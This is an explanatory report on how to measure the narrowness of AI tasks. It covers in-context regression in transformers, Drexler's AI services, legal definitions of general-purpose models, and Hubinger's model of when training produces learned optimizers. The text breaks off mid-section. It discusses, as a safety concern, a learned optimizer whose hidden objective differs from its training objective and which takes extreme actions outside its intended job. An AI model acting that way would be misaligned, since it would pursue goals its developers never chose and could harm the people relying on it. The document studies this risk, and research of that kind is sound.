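# Variation within one task and diversity across tasks as measures of how narrow an AI system is

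## Tasks, instances and optimizers that arise in training

In everyday speech, an AI system is narrow if it does only one kind of job. A network trained only to continue lists of number pairs is extremely narrow in this sense. Yet since 2022 several research groups have found that such a network can learn a general procedure for working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and the rules it can work out vary without limit. This difference between the number of jobs and the variation within one job matters because some proposals for safer AI use many narrow systems in place of one general system, partly in the hope that narrow training will not produce networks that carry out optimization of their own.

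### Linear regression and gradient descent

The number pairs come from linear regression, the job of finding a rule of the form y ≈ w·x from examples. Here x is a list of numbers, y is a single number, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in x; the dot means "multiply each number by its weight and add up the results". If x has only one number, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) point to w = 2, and the answer for x = 3 is then 6. With twenty numbers in each input nobody can see the rule at a glance, and when the outputs contain random noise no w fits them exactly. The usual remedy is to look for the w with the smallest average squared error over the N examples:

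L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One way to find it is a formula known as ordinary least squares, w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X stacks the inputs row by row and y collects the outputs. A variant called ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. The other way is gradient descent, which starts from any w and improves it in small steps, each in the direction in which the error falls fastest:

w ← w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

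The number η sets the size of the step. On the two pairs above, starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.5 and the second gives 0.875. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 2. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) chose linear regression as a test case because several well-understood methods solve it, which makes it possible to compare a network's answers with those of each method.

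Engineers train neural networks by the same stepwise method on a much larger scale. A neural network is a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step, engineers feed the network examples, measure its error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights normally stay fixed after training. In this report, "weight vector" always means the w of a regression problem, and "the network's weights" means the numbers that training sets.

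### A network that fits a rule to its prompt

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The layer computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" and a "value" from each position it may use, compares the query with the keys, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. A small network then processes each position separately. Because the proportions depend on the sequence, a transformer with fixed weights can perform quite different calculations on different inputs.

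The network's prompt is the sequence it receives. For a language model the prompt is text, and for a regression network it is a list x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ followed by the query, an input whose output is missing. In-context learning means that the network adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A language model does this when it receives a few French words with their English translations and then translates the next French word. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that, on the surface, any learning algorithm does this, since it takes in data and produces predictions, and even ordinary least squares would count as an "in-context learner". The network is unusual because its procedure came from training on many prompts and was not written by a programmer.

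In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on regression prompts, with no text. For each prompt they drew a new weight vector of 20 random numbers, drew random inputs and computed the outputs. The network was not given the weight vector and had to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, so it used 32 million weight vectors. The researchers then tested the network on new weight vectors. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns, so the network came close to the best possible method but did not match it.

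Garg and colleagues checked whether the network could have stored the weight vectors from training and looked up the nearest one. Even the best match among all 32 million would leave an error of around 0.2, several hundred times the network's error with 40 examples.

One fitting process has therefore produced another. Gradient descent, run over millions of prompts, sets the network's weights and stops. The finished network then receives a new prompt and, in a single pass, computes something equivalent to an estimate of that prompt's weight vector. This estimate exists only in the temporary values inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a network doing ridge regression in context computes an estimator from the data in the prompt rather than applying one fixed linear rule.

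Researchers disagree about which procedure the network uses. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that it is gradient descent or something close to it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small network that looks more like the closed formula than like several gradient steps.

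### Base optimizers and learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the standard vocabulary for an optimizer that produces another optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. A planning program that compares plans and picks the best one also qualifies. A bottle cap does not qualify, even though somebody chose its shape to keep water in, because it runs no search. On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

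The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the score it uses to select among networks. For the regression network, that score is the squared error of its predictions. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" means "below", the opposite of "meta") and call the objective of its search the mesa-objective. "Learned optimizer" is a plainer name for a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody directly chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to give good results in training.

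Safety researchers worry that a network may acquire a powerful search procedure that nobody intended, and that this search may lead it to extreme actions outside its intended job. They also worry that the network's objective may match the base objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere, so that the network competently pursues the wrong objective.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues think the regression network is a learned optimizer in this sense, and they call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", citing Hubinger's paper. There are two reasons to treat this claim with some care.

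The definition of an optimizer requires a search. A network that took repeated gradient steps on the examples in its prompt would be using a measure of error to improve a candidate solution, which is close enough to count as searching. A network that evaluated the least-squares formula directly would reach the same w without searching, and the two networks might be hard to tell apart from their behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, so whether a particular network counts as one is partly a matter of convention. A workable convention is to count a trained network as a learned optimizer if it searches for a solution, or improves one, while it runs.

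The other difficulty is how the network was trained. Hubinger and colleagues reserved the term mesa-optimization for cases where optimization arises because it helps with some other task, and excluded meta-optimization, where the task itself is to optimize. Regression prompts don't fit clearly into either category. The base objective rewards only correct predictions of y, not fitting a weight vector, but when every prompt has a new weight vector, hardly any other method would work. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that in-context learning in such a set-up is "forced" by the training. They therefore moved to networks that only predict the next element of a sequence, with data from simulated physical-style systems whose state evolves by a fixed rule, and reported gradient-based learning inside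 those networks as well. The regression network is thus good evidence that one task can call for a general procedure, but weaker evidence that such procedures arise when nobody has arranged the data to require them.

### Many services instead of one agent

The question has practical interest because of a proposal by K. Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, defined as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. Much earlier writing had pictured a single system with its own goals that acts in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. In Drexler's proposal, a broad service, such as designing an aircraft, would call on narrower ones. New abilities would come from services that develop other services. Some of these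 would propose designs, some would criticize or test them, and others would predict whether people would approve of the result. Drexler called the whole arrangement comprehensive AI services, and no single part of it needs to be a general agent. He offered it both as a description of how AI development already works and as advice to keep working that way, with language translation as his leading example of a safe service.

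An important step in his argument is separating learning from competence. Developers run the learning algorithm, but the software they release can do its job without learning anything further. In-context learning complicates this because it can happen with frozen weights. The weights of Garg's transformer never change after training, yet it fits a new rule to each prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues considered AI services as a possible safeguard against learned optimizers. They expected highly varied environments to favour networks that search, so they suggested that developers might make learned optimizers less likely by keeping the tasks in training "highly restricted", and that many individual services might together match the abilities of one general system. In the closing post of the online version of their paper, they described two ways a learned optimizer could still appear. The service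 that does the final job for the user could turn out to be one, and so could a service further up the chain whose job is to develop other services. Drexler acknowledged that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintended from AI services and called it a real concern.

### Two meanings of "task"

Advice to restrict the task depends on what "task" means, and the two literatures use the word differently. Drexler's list of tasks includes translating languages, steering cars, recognizing faces and beating Go masters, so a single task covers every sentence someone might want translated. Hubinger and colleagues define the task as the training distribution together with the base objective, and call a single case a "task instance". In both usages, predicting the missing output in regression prompts is one task.

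The regression papers count each hidden weight vector as a separate task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) state this convention most plainly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, where "task diversity" is the number of different weight vectors in training. By that count Garg's network trained on 32 million tasks, although in Drexler's sense it trained on one. A developer who trains a network only for regression has restricted the task as far as Drexler would ask, but may also have given it enormous task diversity in the sense of Raventós and colleagues. Someone who read in one literature that task diversity brings out general procedures, and in the other that services have narrow tasks, could easily conclude that services are in no danger of acquiring such procedures. That inference would be invalid because the two literatures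 use "task" in different senses.

From here on, "task" means the whole job a network trains for, and "instance" means one case of it. "Regression problem" means what the regression papers call a task. "Required solution" means what a system has to work out, or apply, to handle an instance well.

| Task | Instance | Required solution |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: predict the missing output in a list of pairs | One prompt of example pairs with a query | The weight vector that links inputs to outputs in that prompt |
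| Translation: turn text in one language into another | One sentence to translate | A reading of that sentence, and wording that carries it over |
| Chess: choose a good move | One position | A plan, or a line of play, that suits that position |

Instances and required solutions can vary separately. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed pool of weight vectors before training and took each prompt's vector from that pool, but drew new inputs and noise for every prompt. A pool of one vector would still yield an unlimited number of different prompts, all with the same required solution. In regression, the researcher sets the size of the pool and can count the solutions exactly. Nobody has a comparable count for translation or chess, where deciding whether two sentences require the same reading, or two positions the same plan, is a matter of judgement.

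## Three ways to measure how narrow a task is

A task can be narrow in its inputs, in its outputs, or in what the system has to work out to get from one to the other. Someone who calls a translation service narrow usually means only that it does one job, which doesn't tell us whether the task is narrow in any of these three ways. We can put a rough number on each, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

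### The input domain

The input domain is the set of inputs a system may receive, together with how often each one occurs. The natural quantity here is entropy, the standard measure of variety in information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x. Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the input. Eight equally likely inputs give 3 bits, and a million give about 20. If one of the million turns up 99 percent of the time and the others share the other 1 percent, the entropy falls to about 0.3 bits, because the system nearly always receives the same input. For inputs made of real numbers, as in regression, entropy has no upper limit unless one fixes the number of decimal places.

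California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest AI models, uses a loose version of this idea. It defines a "foundation model" partly by its training on a broad data set, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Input variety can make a task look broader than it is when one rule covers every input. If every regression prompt uses the same weight vector, the network only has to store 20 numbers and multiply, however much the prompts vary. Input variety can also make a task look too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that must find its way through a single long maze, so the entropy of the inputs is zero. But if the route has 10,000 left-or-right turns, it takes 10,000 bits to write down, and a program that can solve any maze may well be shorter. A training process that strongly favours short programs could then produce a general maze-solver from one maze.

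### The output format

A task's output can be a yes or no, a label, a number, a move, a picture or a text. If the task permits a finite number of outputs, the output's size in bits is log₂ of that number. A yes-or-no answer takes 1 bit. A chess move takes about 12 bits, enough to name the starting and target squares. A text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits.

The European Commission uses output format, together with the amount of computation in training, as a first test of whether a model is "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because they allow flexible content across many distinct tasks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act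 unpacked 27* explains that the guidelines treat language in particular as a strong sign of generality because of its role in reasoning and in representing knowledge.

The Commission had to allow exceptions from the start. Its guidelines do not treat a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even though it produces text and may be large. A short answer also doesn't show that a task is simple, because almost any hard problem can be posed as a yes-or-no question. For example, "Does White have a forced win from this chess position?" has a one-bit answer, but finding it can be as hard as playing the game.

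### The variety of required solutions

The third measure is how many different solutions a task requires and how much they differ. If S is the required solution, one can count its distinct values or compute its entropy H(S). If the input X determines the solution, H(S) is at most H(X) and can be far lower. In regression with a pool of M equally likely weight vectors, H(S) is log₂ M bits. A pool of one vector gives 0 bits, and the 32 million vectors used to train Garg's network give about 25 bits.

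This is close to task diversity in the regression papers. It also resembles N in Hubinger's model of when learned search is worthwhile, where N is the number of instances that each need a completely different policy.

Entropy doesn't measure how much the solutions differ from one another. A thousand weight vectors pointing in nearly the same direction have the same entropy as a thousand pointing in all directions, although a network could treat the first thousand as small corrections to a single answer. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore measured number and spread separately. They used weight vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere (in ten dimensions, in most of their experiments), and drew the training vectors from a cap around one pole. The angle φ from the pole to the edge of the cap sets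 the spread. At φ = 15° all the vectors are similar, and at φ = 180° the cap covers the whole sphere. They trained 480 networks on combinations of twelve angles and pools of 4 to 2,048 vectors. A network's performance on new weight vectors depended on both the number and the spread of its training vectors.

Researchers who study the same regression problems define task diversity differently. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, note that some papers count weight vectors while others count families of functions, such as linear and quadratic rules. They propose another definition, in which training is diverse if the weight vectors come from several overlapping groups. Suppose only three of the numbers in each input ever matter. In one group of rules the output depends on the first and second numbers, and in another it depends on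 the second and third. Kwon and colleagues call a mixture of these groups diverse, but not training in which all three weights vary freely, even though this includes every rule in the mixture and many more. Their definition suits their study of whether shared structure speeds up learning, but it can rate a less demanding task as more diverse.

### Seven tasks compared

The table gives the three measures for seven tasks. The figures in bits are upper limits from simple counting, and the true entropies are lower wherever some inputs are impossible or rare. For example, each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be empty, X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. A chess square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ boards. The cat-versus-dog classifier is an example from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a proposal for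 how to define and test general intelligence.

| Task | Input domain | Output format | Variety of required solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Small: at most 14.3 bits | One of 9 squares: 3.2 bits | Low: a few simple rules give perfect play |
| Labelling random noise (a million fixed images, ten labels) | Medium: 20 bits | One of 10 labels: 3.3 bits | Unclear: only ten labels, but a million unrelated pairings |
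| Image classification (cat or dog, 150 × 150 pixels) | Large: up to 540,000 bits | Cat or dog: 1 bit | Low: the same visual features serve for every picture |
| Regression from examples | Unlimited, apart from rounding | One number | High: a new weight vector for every prompt |
| Chess | Medium: at most 237 bits | One move: about 12 bits | High: a plan or line of play for each position |
| Translation | Very large: any text in the source language | Text of any length | High, but nobody has counted the readings |
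| Next-word prediction | Very large: any text | One word from 50,000: under 16 bits | Very high: covers other tasks wherever people have written them down |

Tic-tac-toe is narrow by all three measures, and translation is broad by all three. The measures disagree on most of the other rows. Telling cats from dogs is far broader than chess when judged by inputs, since a small photograph carries thousands of times more bits than a chessboard, but narrower when judged by required solutions. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly give image classifiers as an example of networks that in general do not optimize anything, and chess as a game where the best programs search during play.

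Judging tasks by their output format puts regression among the narrowest, because its answer is one number. It also makes a single step of next-word prediction seem narrower than translating a sentence, even though a program that repeats the step can write any text, including the translation.

Labeling images of random noise is an awkward case for the third measure. If the required solution is the correct label, there are ten solutions and the entropy is 3.3 bits, about the same as for a move in tic-tac-toe. But a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe, while no rule predicts the labels of a million noise images, so a network must store about 3.3 million bits to get them all right. If each pairing of an image with its label counts as a solution instead, the variety is enormous, but it doesn't lead a network to learn a general procedure, because no procedure would help. Variety matters only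 if the solutions have something in common that a system can exploit.

### Fifty tasks or one

A count of tasks depends on how someone chooses to describe the data. None of the three measures uses such a count, although counting tasks is probably the most common way to judge how general a system is.

Take a company that translates English into fifty languages with a single network. Every input consists of a label, such as "into Finnish", and a sentence. One engineer describes this as fifty tasks, and a colleague describes it as one task, translation, whose input happens to include the name of a language. In symbols, let t be the label, x the sentence, y the correct translation and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output. The engineer who sees fifty tasks minimizes the left side of this equation, and the colleague minimizes the right side:

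Σₜ p(t) · E[ ℓ(f(t, x), y) | t ] = E[ ℓ(f(z), y) ], where z = (t, x)

The two sides are equal for every network f. If the examples also arrive in the same order, every gradient step is the same and so is the finished network. Anyone could also do the reverse and split one task, English-to-Finnish translation, into three (legal, medical and literary translation) without changing the data. The number of tasks is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn.

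The relabelling argument assumes one network, the same mix of examples and a label that the network receives either way. If there are instead fifty separate networks, one for each language, each gets different data from what the joint network gets, so the results may differ. Drexler proposes separate services of this kind, so the argument does not refute his proposal. It does mean that any benefit must come from each network's data and capacity, not from describing its work as a single task.

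Removing the label also changes what the network has to do. Suppose a regression network is trained on a pool of fifty weight vectors. If each prompt begins with the number of its vector, the network can store the fifty vectors in a table and look up the right one. Without that number, it has to infer from the examples in the prompt which vector is in use. The regression papers would count fifty tasks in both cases, so their count doesn't capture this difference.

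The number of tasks a system does is a useful rough guide to how narrow it is, because systems that do more tasks usually handle more varied data. But the count is unreliable in the cases that matter here, because fifty near-identical tasks add almost nothing to what a network must learn, and a single regression task can require a new solution every time.

Next-word prediction is the extreme case. Training uses one type of input, one type of output and one objective, predicting the next word. But text includes translations, answers to questions, code, records of chess games and tables of numbers. When the preceding words make clear which task is involved, they serve the same purpose as the label in the translation example. Predicting the next word after "The French for 'bread' is" requires a translation, and predicting the next line of a program requires some programming. Kwon and colleagues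 list logical reasoning, sentiment classification, translation and code generation among the fields in which language models have made progress. Defining "narrow" as "trained on one task" would therefore classify the most general existing AI systems as narrow.

### Where the input ends and the solution begins

The variety of required solutions survives relabelling better than a count of tasks, since it does not change when somebody renames the jobs. It has a weakness of its own, which regression shows clearly. Ridge regression predicts the missing output by the formula

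ŷ = x_q · (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where x_q is the query, X and y hold the examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. Everything on the right comes from the prompt or stays constant. One can therefore say that each prompt requires a different weight vector, and the variety is then unlimited. One can equally say that every prompt requires the same thing, namely this formula, and then the variety is one.

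Any task with definite right answers allows both descriptions. At one extreme, the "solution" is the complete rule from inputs to outputs, so there is always exactly one. Chollet uses the word this way. His solutions are programs that handle a whole task, such as chess, in which a board position is one "situation". At the other extreme, the "solution" is just the output, and the third measure becomes a version of output format. The interesting quantity lies in between, and somebody has to decide where. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their N. One environment might keep its main features and vary randomly in the details, while another falls into two very different groups, and they note that it is then unclear which has more instances.

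Stopping at the weight vector makes sense for regression because once a system has the vector, it no longer needs the examples, and the only step left is a multiplication that is always the same. A chess plan is a less clear stopping point, since players revise their plans and two quite different plans can lead to the same good move.

A more promising fix is to compare the space a network needs to store a task's solutions with the space it needs for a procedure that computes them, rather than count the solutions. Suppose there are N solutions of s bits each, and a procedure that computes any of them takes c bits to write down. Storing all the solutions takes about N × s bits, so a network with limited room does better to compute them once N × s is much larger than c, provided the procedure runs fast enough.

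This comparison gives sensible answers for the hard cases above. A pool of fifty weight vectors with 20 entries each contains 1,000 numbers, which even a small network can hold. Garg's 32 million vectors contain 640 million numbers, about 67 times the number of weights in the network. A network has to store the labels of random noise because no procedure is shorter than the list of labels. The single maze has N = 1, but s is so large that a search procedure can still take up less room. It also no longer matters whether we call ridge regression one function or many, because carrying it out takes the same resources under both descriptions.

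The drawback of this repair is that narrowness then depends on the network and the training process as well as the task. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on a program's length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on its running time to work against them, since a network with little time to run does better with rules of thumb already worked out in training. They also point out that a purely tabular system, which learns the right output for every input separately, can never become an optimizer, however varied its task is. Another drawback is that nobody can calculate c in general, because there is no method for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

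Even when computing answers takes fewer resources than storing them, the trained network need not be a learned optimizer, because a network that evaluates the ridge formula directly does not search.

### Chollet's generalization difficulty

Chollet also compares programs by their length, but for a different purpose. He wants to reward systems that cope with situations they were not prepared for, so he needs a way to say how much of a task is new. His formula for the "generalization difficulty" of a task is

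GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

H here means the length of the shortest program that produces something, not entropy. Sol is the shortest program that performs well enough when the system is tested, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into one that passes the test. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and the conversion program is 250, the difficulty is 0.25. The formula gives the part of the solution that TrainSol is missing, although Chollet describes it in words as the part that TrainSol explains. A value of zero means that TrainSol already passes the test.

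He illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, −0.75 has the label False and 0.15 has the label True. The shortest program that fits both is "x is greater than 0", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose label is True. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. So being ready for new situations can require information that was useless in training.

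In regression, generalization difficulty can be low even when the variety of solutions is high. If a network trains on a fresh weight vector in every prompt, the simplest good program is a fitting procedure such as least squares, which also works on the test prompts. The difficulty is then close to zero, although the variety is as high as it could be. If the network trains on one weight vector and faces the same test, which uses other vectors, the simplest program just stores the training vector and lacks nearly everything it needs for the test. Chollet's formula measures the distance between training and use, which matters for whether a system fails outside its training range but reveals little about how much it has to work out inside that range.

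Measuring a task by program length also leaves out running time, which Chollet lists only as a possible addition. A program that plays perfectly by trying every continuation needs little more than the rules of the game, so the one for chess is not much longer than the one for tic-tac-toe. But the tic-tac-toe program finishes almost at once, while the chess program would never finish in practice. Comparing only their lengths makes the two games look alike and misses the reason that chess players and chess programs need plans, shortcuts and selective search.

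### Narrow and general in law

Legal definitions mostly rely on counting tasks. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a "wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a test of computation and output format, but the result is only a presumption, which can be overridden if the model's range of tasks is narrower or wider than the test suggests. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

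Besides transcription, the exceptions cover models specialized in enlarging images, forecasting the weather or playing games, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Bird & Bird add a model that fills in missing parts of a picture and one that makes songs from the user's lyrics. Each of these is one job as an ordinary customer would count it. California's SB 53 uses broader language and sets three conditions that must all be met: broad training data, a design for generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The first two correspond to the input domain and the output format. The third is again a count of jobs, and neither law has a test for how much the required solutions vary within a job.

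The Commission regulates general-purpose models because other companies build them into many products and need to know what they can do, so it makes sense to ask how many recognizable jobs a model can perform. The relabelling argument matters little here, since a court can tell transcription from medical advice. But a model that plays only chess is legally narrow whatever its size. Garg's regression network, with 9.5 million weights, is also far below the Commission's threshold, which corresponds to the compute typically used to train a model with a billion weights. A developer who used these legal definitions to decide which systems might contain learned optimizers would overlook both models.

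Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four approaches to making "distinct tasks" more precise for the AI Act, based on the number of tasks, performance, adaptability and emergence. Relabelling is a problem mainly for the first, since a lawyer can divide one job into ten on paper but cannot make a system more adaptable that way.

Chollet's scale of generality is based on novelty instead of a count. A tic-tac-toe program that tries every possibility does not generalize on this scale, because nothing about the game is uncertain. "Local" generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution, as a classifier of cats and dogs does. "Broad" generalization means handling situations the developers could not foresee across a whole field of activity, as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would require. "Extreme" generalization means handling entirely new kinds of task, and Chollet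 reserves "generality" for a version that spans the range of human experience. Garg's network generalizes only locally when its test prompts come from the same distribution as its training prompts, even though it fits a new rule to each one.

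## The argument that varied instances favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues based their advice about restricted tasks on a simple model of where optimization happens. They assume that a system needs a certain amount of optimization to perform well, and that either training or the trained network can do it. Training has to spread its optimization over every instance the network might receive, whereas a network that searches while it runs can apply all of its optimization to the current instance. Searching therefore offers a larger advantage when the instances are more varied.

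### Optimization in training and at run time

The model measures optimization in bits. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

This measure is hard to apply to real training. In the comments on the online version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches. Someone suggested in reply measuring the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in a million does, training has supplied about 20 bits. Nobody can compute that fraction for a large network, so any numbers put into the model are illustrative.

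Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimization in many systems of the time to happen during training, since developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. This would produce a network of well-tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb. They thought this approach was already failing in games such as chess, where the best programs relied on a search that programmers had built in. They also compared plants with animals. Evolution tunes a plant's responses directly, and those responses stay simple because they have to work across a wide range of conditions. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response to its current situation, even if none of its ancestors met it.

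### The model with numbers

Suppose an environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. The best amount of run-time search is then

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The symbols are:

- P is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
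- x is the optimization that the trained network does for itself on each instance.
- f(x) is what training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search. It cannot exceed P.
- N is the number of instances that need different policies.

Giving the network the ability to search uses f(x) of training's P bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning the network's policy directly. These have to be divided among N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The x bits that the network adds through its own search are not divided, because it applies them afresh to each instance.

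Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, so that each bit of search uses ten bits that could have gone to tuning. Those ten bits would have given each instance 10/N bits, so search is the better use only if N is greater than 10. At N = 5, each bit of search gives an instance 1 bit but takes away 2, so the best x is 0 and each instance gets 1,000/5 = 200 bits. At N = 100, each bit of search gives an instance 1 bit and takes away only 0.1, so training should put everything into search. The best x is then 100, and each instance gets 100 bits, compared with 10 without search.

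The break-even point of 10 does not depend on P. Doubling the amount of training would allow twice as much search, but it would not change whether search is worthwhile. In this version of the model, training less would therefore make a learned optimizer weaker but would not prevent one from arising.

A straight line is a convenient choice for f, but other shapes change the result. In general, another bit of search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits from training. If f(x) = x²/10, for example, the first bits take little from training and later ones take more, so some search is worthwhile even when N is small. The best x is 5N, up to the budget's limit of 100.

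| N | Bits per instance without search | Best result with f(x) = 10x | Best result with f(x) = x²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 200 (x = 0) | 212.5 (x = 25) |
| 10 | 100 | 100 (any x up to 100) | 125 (x = 50) |
| 20 | 50 | 100 (x = 100) | 100 (x = 100) |
| 100 | 10 | 100 (x = 100) | 100 (x = 100) |

Search appears suddenly at N = 10 with the straight line but grows steadily with the curve, so in the latter case keeping the number of instances below some threshold does not make a developer safe from search.

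On the opposite curve, the first bits of search are the hardest to add. With f(x) = 100√x and N = 20, each instance gets 50 bits without search and 100 bits with full search, but only 46 bits at x = 1 and about 44 at x = 6. The total doesn't return to 50 until x = 25. Gradient descent works in small steps that each reduce the error, so it could easily stay at x = 0 and never find the better arrangement. Hubinger and colleagues call this difficulty "reachability" and suspect that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. This curve seems the most realistic of the three, since a network gains nothing from listing candidate moves until it can compare them.

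### The argument from compression

The model concerns how well a network performs, but a separate argument applies even when a searching network and a bundle of heuristics perform equally well in training. Interviewing Hubinger for the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan suggested that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so it might be easier to reason about behaviour alone. Hubinger answered that if two such networks behave alike in training, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some kinds of network more readily than others.

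One bias in training is towards simplicity, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Training then needs to encode only how to find a good policy, not the policy itself. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to reduce complexity most in tasks where many details vary but the broad structure stays the same.

The saving can be large even in the example of a single long maze. A program that finds a path through any maze fits into fewer than 200 characters of Python, or 1,600 bits, while a stored route of 10,000 turns takes 10,000 bits. A training process that selected only for the shortest program would therefore produce the path-finding program.

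The maze has N = 1, so if f(x) = 10x, there would be no search under the first model, because each bit of search would take ten bits away from tuning and add only one. The two arguments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and reducing the variety of instances weakens only the first.

It is much less clear that real training favours short programs. In support, Hubinger and colleagues mention penalties on large weights, the limited size of a network, and evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But they also note that evolution selects DNA, which is far too small to describe a brain connection by connection, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly and so puts less pressure on the network to compress. Limits on running time also count against search, because a network can read out a stored route at once, while a path-finder may have to explore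 most of the maze. Hubinger and colleagues also speculate that the smallest logic circuit for a problem can never be a learned optimizer.

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defended the compression argument by counting weight settings. If a policy needs fewer weights, more of the remaining weights can take any value, so more settings of the whole network produce that policy and training is more likely to hit on one. Suppose a network has 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1. A policy that fixes 30 of them is compatible with 2⁷⁰ settings, and one that fixes 50 is compatible with 2⁵⁰, about a million times fewer.

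Ivan Vendrov disagreed in a comment under the post. He argued that ordinary training favours networks with small weights, which are not necessarily equivalent to short programs. If most weights were free to vary, he wrote, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they could only shrink such models to about half their size before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free was already a lot. He also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that favouring small weights might also favour simple programs.

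Another argument, from johnswentworth, was that efficient search seldom means trying complete plans one after another. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time. Methods of this kind work on many problems and avoid most of the computation that brute force requires. Vendrov said the argument had moved him substantially towards expecting networks to learn something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. He still rejected the compression argument for the machine learning of the time.

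### Whether separate services reduce the variety

The first model is the basis for the suggestion to build many separate, restricted services, which Hubinger and colleagues call "task restriction". But N is the number of instances that need distinct policies, so dividing a system into services lowers N only if each service's instances need fewer distinct policies.

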